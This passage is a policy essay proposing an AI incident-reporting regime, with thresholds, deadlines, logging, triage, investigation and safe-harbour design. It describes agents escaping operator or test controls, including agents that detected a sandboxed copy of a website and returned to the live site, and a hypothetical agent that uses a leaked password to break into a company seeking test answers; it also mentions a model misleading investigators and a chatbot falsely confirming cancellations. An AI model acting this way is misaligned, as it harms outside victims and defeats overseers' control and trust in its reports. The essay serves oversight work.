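Police investigating fraud can start from a bank account, but the victim of a runaway AI agent may have only the address of a rented server that the agent's operator shares with thousands of other customers. The developer may not know about the harm if someone else was running the model or if the damage happened after the conversation ended.

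Very few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could assign an official to each of them. But having so few companies weakens some methods that work elsewhere. Removing a company's name from a report hardly disguises it when there are only six candidates, as the small railroad found with confidential reporting. Comparing complaints about one product with complaints about all the others is also less informative when the others come from only two or three large rivals.

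### The threshold

Officials drafting a law will often have few existing rules to build on. Schwab and colleagues searched for rules on serious AI incidents in 20 jurisdictions, leaving out the US and China. In 78 of their 105 records on this subject, they confirmed that there was no rule. Two of the UK's 44 provisions on general-purpose AI dealt with reporting serious incidents.

To catch cases like the Hugging Face break-in, an AI law could cover both harm that has happened and, like the FDA's device rule, faults that would be likely to cause harm next time. These events would be reportable:

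- a death, serious injury, serious damage or breach of fundamental rights that a model may have caused or contributed to
- a significant action by an agent, outside its task, that reaches a system, account or person outside the company running it
- any other escape from an operator's controls that would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again
- a group of smaller incidents with the same apparent cause, once their combined harm is serious

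The visa applications would qualify because they reached a government website. If an agent opened the wrong folder and stopped, the incident would not qualify, but the company would record it and include it in a quarterly total. This threshold follows GovAI's argument on serious near misses and the Forum's on the rest.

The second and third tests resemble the definition of a "control incident" in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which excludes agents acting on an attacker's instructions. A reporting law should include these cases, because a hospital needs the same help whether or not someone tricked the agent that broke into it.

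The reporting duty also has to cover testing. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would apply only after deployment, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, at least for the unreleased model mainly responsible.

Before the law takes effect, officials should apply the draft to past incidents to see which ones it would miss. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) similarly applied its own eight criteria to real cases, and identified design patterns that cause current frameworks to systematically miss incidents.

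### Who reports

Whoever is running the model should report incidents, whether they are the developer, an outside evaluator or a business that has built the model into a product. They should report to both the agency and the developer, as a hospital reports a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as something to clarify, so the law should settle it explicitly.

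Consumers mostly complain to the business that served them. Businesses with a chatbot should therefore forward complaints of harm to the agency once a week, naming the model and version.

Matias and Zhang's criticism of computing thresholds suggests creating two reporting duties. Anyone whose agent does something on the reportable list would have to send a short notice, however small the model. Only large developers, evaluators and businesses running many agents would also have to keep detailed logs and write full reports. A hobbyist with a downloaded model may well ignore the law, so victims and researchers need their own way to report incidents.

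Employees and evaluators who make reports also need protection from retaliation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law doesn't give evaluation providers this protection. An evaluator that hopes for another contract from the same developer has a reason to keep quiet.

A single form should satisfy every agency that wants the information. Without one, reporting requirements multiply. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates.

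### First notice and full report

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI apologised for its month-long delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The Frontier Model Forum worries that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. Two-stage reporting addresses both problems by requiring preliminary findings early and an explanation of the cause after the investigation.

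| When | What the reporter sends |
|---|---|
| Immediately | A warning to anyone the agent is harming |
| Within 24 hours if the incident affects outsiders or continues, otherwise 72 hours | What happened, which model and version, who may be affected, whether it has stopped, and a phone number |
| Every four weeks | An update |
| 60 days after the first notice | The cause, a timeline, a repair plan and whatever remains unknown |

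The first deadline should start when an employee, contractor or automated monitor has information that reasonably suggests a reportable incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Fifteen days seems too long for this regime because the reporting threshold already excludes mild incidents.

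The EU's code of practice makes the final report due 60 days after the incident ends, so a company can postpone the report by leaving the incident open. Counting the 60 days from the first notice prevents this.

Each notice should also give the date the incident began and the date the company detected it, because slow detection caused most of the delay in the Philadelphia case that Hoefer describes.

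### Logs

Cruise's video showed its car dragging a pedestrian, which the company's written reports left out. For an AI agent, the equivalent of that video is a record of its instructions, model version, tool use, network connections, messages to other agents and changes to its memory. Companies should also record each alert from their monitoring software and who dismissed it. They should keep all these records for a year, and for longer if an incident occurs, in a form that neither staff nor agents can easily alter.

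The law has to list these items because companies may otherwise keep fewer records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies sometimes document less when they fear the records will help someone sue them.

Logs can also help trace agents. The federal guidance recommends sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway. If every large operator kept its gateway records, a victim could give the agency the time of an attack and the server address, and the agency could ask each operator to search for a match. Requiring agents to identify themselves online would also help, but a runaway agent might stop doing so.

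These records will contain private conversations. Sidhu and colleagues list balancing useful monitoring data against privacy as an open problem. One partial answer is to encrypt the records and let investigators read only the parts related to an incident.

### Triage and routing

When an AI agency receives a report, it should first check whether anyone can still stop the harm. It should not give priority to the largest losses, as some of the British fraud bureau's rules did. A report about an AI agent that is still active should reach a duty officer at any hour.

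*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes an order for the remaining decisions. The reviewer checks whether AI was a cause and whether the case is outside the system's scope, as military uses are. The reviewer immediately escalates any case involving AI help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of control, even before harm is confirmed. For other cases, the reviewer decides whether the incident is isolated or part of a pattern, then rates the harm on a five-level scale.

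That sequence makes sense for international emergencies, but a national agency should apply the first step less strictly. It may be unclear whether AI was a cause until someone examines the logs, so a reviewer who is unsure should forward the report with a question attached instead of rejecting it.

The agency should send each report to the body that handles that kind of harm, such as the police for fraud or the health regulator for medical harm, and stay responsible for the case until that body accepts it. Otherwise agencies could pass AI reports back and forth, as happened with the British fraud cases. Every month, staff should also read a random sample of the reports they have set aside.

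### Acknowledgement and outcome

Fraud victims who hear nothing can't tell whether to keep waiting. The agency should send each reporter a receipt with a case number. Within 30 days, it should tell them whether it will investigate, refer the case, group it with similar reports or do nothing, and why. It should write again when the case closes. Anonymous reporters can use the case number and a password to read messages and answer questions.

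### Independent investigation

METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation, which is a good reason to make some investigations compulsory, as GovAI proposes. The investigators should work in a separate office, like the NTSB, that can demand logs, question staff and rerun the model but cannot fine anyone. They should investigate any case involving a death, a large escape or a possible failure by the regulator itself.

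Investigators need to read a model's logs even if they can interview it. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They add that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. In the UK AI Security Institute's replay, the model's answers about the attack often didn't match what it did.

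### Checking the repair

Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses even after the company said it had repaired the cars. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a similar failed fix in an AI incident from October 2026. The evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that didn't exist. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to it twice.

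A company should give a date for its repair. An independent tester should then repeat the original scenario, with variations, enough times to detect a rare failure. For 90 days afterwards, the company should report every recurrence, however minor.

### Publication

The CFPB studies suggest that people use complaint data when it names companies. Within 30 days of the first notice, the agency should publish the names of the company and model, the type and severity of the incident, the dates, and the status of the repair. It should withhold victims' names and any instructions an attacker could copy.

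Few governments publish records of individual AI incidents. One test in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, by Qiao and colleagues, is whether a country has published any official record of receiving or handling a specific AI incident since 2024.

Other developers need more technical detail than the public does. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how the agreement is used unclear. The agency could send restricted details through the Forum, but it would also have to reach evaluators and companies that aren't members.

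### Staff and budget

Once reviewers have more usable reports than they can read, additional reports don't lead to more action. The budget should therefore start from the hours of work the law creates. The figures below are invented.

| Work in a year | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | 600 | 20 | 12,000 |
| Complaints from the public | 40,000 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
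| Independent investigations | 12 | 1,500 | 18,000 |
| Repair checks | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Total | | | 42,000 |

If each employee has 1,500 working hours a year for cases, the agency needs 28 people. If public complaints double and the budget stays the same, the agency will have to find another 10,000 hours, which is the time it spends on nearly seven of its 12 investigations. A levy on large developers, set by a formula to rise with the workload, would protect the agency better than a yearly request to legislators.

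### Measuring whether it works

The agency should publish these measures every quarter. Each can look better than it should, so the last column says what else to check.

| Part of the regime | Measure | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Share of serious incidents revealed by outsiders that the company had already reported | Outsiders may have stopped looking |
| Who reports | Share of incidents reported by two or more parties | Companies may copy each other's notices |
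| First notice | Median days from start to detection, and from detection to notice | A company may record a late detection date |
| Logs | Share of investigations in which logs show what the agent did | Investigators may choose easy cases |
| Triage | Share of reports with a recorded decision in 30 days, and serious cases found in the random sample | Staff may close cases to meet the deadline |
| Feedback | Share of reporters who got an outcome and a reason | The reasons may be form letters |
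| Investigation | Share of recommendations that recipients have carried out | Investigators may recommend only easy changes |
| Repairs | Share with no recurrence in 90 days | Nobody may be looking for recurrences |
| Publication | Share of incidents published within 30 days | Entries may be too vague to use |
| Staff | Age of the oldest unread report | Managers may delete or close old reports |

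### A safe harbour for AI developers

A company that finds an escape in its own logs may decide that reporting it is too expensive. Suppose a candid report would cost $1 million in legal trouble, and outsiders would discover a hidden incident one time in ten. A company that cares only about money will stay silent unless discovery would cost it more than $10 million. A safe harbour that reduced the cost of reporting to $200,000 would lower that threshold to $2 million. A law can combine a safe harbour with a higher penalty for concealment, which would also encourage reporting.

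Some evidence suggests that legal protection matters to potential reporters. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But the survey recorded only what physicians said they would do, and a company's lawyers may be harder to reassure.

The protection should prevent the report and what staff tell investigators from being used as evidence for a penalty over the reported event. Logs and other original records should stay available to courts, and victims should still be able to claim compensation. To qualify, a company would have to report on time and before outsiders reveal the incident, preserve the evidence, and complete the repair. The protection would not cover deliberate violations or deaths.

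Under these terms, OpenAI would have received no protection for the Hugging Face incident, but Anthropic might have received some for the visa applications if it had reported them promptly after discovering them.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which seems right because aviation's success with them may not carry over to AI. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete intensely, that the industry has almost no unions to help run a programme, and that a close relationship with the regulator could lead to capture. A state's safe harbour also doesn't bind federal prosecutors or authorities abroad. A regulator could run a two-year pilot, count the incidents companies reported before anyone else noticed them, and end the pilot if that number didn't rise.

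### Objections

The burden of reporting is the easiest objection to answer for large developers and the hardest for small businesses. NHTSA's estimate for automated vehicle crashes works out to about two hours per report. A first notice of an AI incident could be as quick, but reconstructing what 1,000 agents did could take weeks. That is a good reason to require full reports only from larger companies and only for serious incidents.

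Some critics think developers are the wrong focus. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, examines the three state laws. In a separate AEI article, *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in every industry that uses AI matters as much as managing frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone. This is a strong argument for making businesses and evaluators report. A central agency is still needed, because a bank regulator and a health regulator could each see only part of a problem in the same model.

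Neely suggests that voluntary reports may come first and regulation later, as happened when insurers paid for ship and electrical safety inspections before governments required them. Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts of their incident though no law required it. Neely admits that two reports are weak evidence for this and that both organisations had reputations to protect. Each also knew that the other would publish, a pressure that a company doesn't face if it discovers an escape nobody else has noticed.

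The objection that reports would overload the agency applies mainly to complaints from the public. There are so few frontier developers that the agency should be able to handle their compulsory reports, but users of a popular chatbot could submit more complaints than it can read. Software can group these complaints, and people should check random samples to see whether they were grouped correctly.

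Security leaks are a more serious risk, because a file describing how agents escape each developer's controls would be very useful to attackers. The agency should keep those details apart from the ordinary case record, let few people see them and delete what it no longer needs. It may sometimes be safer for investigators to examine the material at the company and take away only their conclusions. That gives the company more control over the evidence, so a third party should keep a locked copy of the logs.

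Capture by industry is difficult to prevent because so few people understand the technology. Between the work on Carnegie's report and its publication, one of its writers moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is. They aren't evidence of bias, and Carnegie discloses all three. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have investigated would help, as would the separate investigation office.

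### An agent leaves its test

In this hypothetical case, an evaluation firm is testing a developer's unreleased model. The times start from the escape.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The agent gets out through a server that should only download software |
| Hour 3 | It uses a leaked password to enter a delivery company's systems and look for test answers |
| Hour 5 | The evaluator's monitor flags the traffic, which starts the 24-hour deadline. An engineer stops the agent and locks the logs |
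| Hour 6 | The evaluator phones the delivery company, which changes the password, and then the developer |
| Hour 11 | The evaluator sends the first notice |
| Hour 12 | The agency's duty officer asks whether any copies are still running. A search for the server's address finds a report from two days earlier, in which a software library described strange traffic |
| Hour 15 | The evaluator searches its gateway records and finds an earlier escape that its monitor missed |
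| Day 2 | The agency warns other evaluators that use the same type of server |
| Day 4 | Independent investigators take the case and demand the logs |
| Day 30 | The agency publishes a short entry without the password or the escape route |
| Day 60 | The evaluator's full report identifies the server's settings as the cause and proposes a repair |
| Day 75 | A tester runs the scenario 3,000 times. Agents escape in four runs by using a numerical address |
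| Day 90 | After a second repair, another 3,000 runs produce no escape, and 90 days of extra reporting begin |

SB 53 would not require anyone to report this incident. The software library's report would not have led to action by itself, but it became useful once the duty officer could connect it with the evaluator's notice.

If the monitor had missed both escapes, the delivery company might have been the first to notice. It could report the server's address and the time of the intrusion, and the agency could ask each large operator to search its gateway records. That search would identify this evaluator, but not someone running a downloaded model on a hijacked computer. The police would then have an ordinary hacking case with no obvious suspect.

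### Three hundred small complaints

In the second hypothetical case, five online shops use the same customer service chatbot. It sometimes tells customers that it has cancelled their subscription when it hasn't, and each of them loses about $30. No single complaint would meet the threshold in SB 53 or the EU AI Act. The argument for reporting every incident, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, is that some harms look insignificant alone but become severe together. Weekly complaint files can reveal such a pattern without a full report on each $30 loss.

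*Designing escalation criteria* proposes monitoring ongoing harms against a tolerance, a level that should prompt action. Suppose the agency normally gets five complaints a week that this chatbot claimed to have done things it hadn't. If complaints arrive independently, 12 or more would occur by chance in about one week in 180, so the agency sets its tolerance at 12. Using the chatbot's own history avoids comparing it with two or three rivals that may have quite different customers.

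| Week | New complaints | Total | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 20 | 20 | Normal level. The developer updates the model at the end of week 4 |
| 5 | 14 | 34 | The count passes the limit, and an analyst reads all 14 |
| 6 | 26 | 60 | The agency asks the developer and the shops for their logs |
| 7 | 40 | 100 | The logs show the chatbot confirming cancellations without using the cancellation tool |
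| 8 | 40 | 140 | The developer repairs the fault |
| 9–12 | 160 | 300 | Complaints continue while the agency checks the repair |

Complaints in weeks 9 to 12 may concern conversations from before the repair, because many customers discover the problem only when their next monthly bill arrives. To judge whether the repair worked, the agency therefore has to sort complaints by the date of the conversation. It also takes a random sample of 3,000 cancellation requests from after the repair and finds that the chatbot used the tool every time. The agency can then be 95% confident that the fault affects no more than about one request in 1,000.

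The developer searches the older logs and finds 41,000 customers who got a false confirmation, so fewer than 1% had complained. The 41,000 customers lost about $1.2 million in total. The AI agency refers the refunds to a consumer regulator with power over the shops, and the regulator has the shops repay all of these customers. The 300 people who complained also get a message explaining what their reports uncovered.
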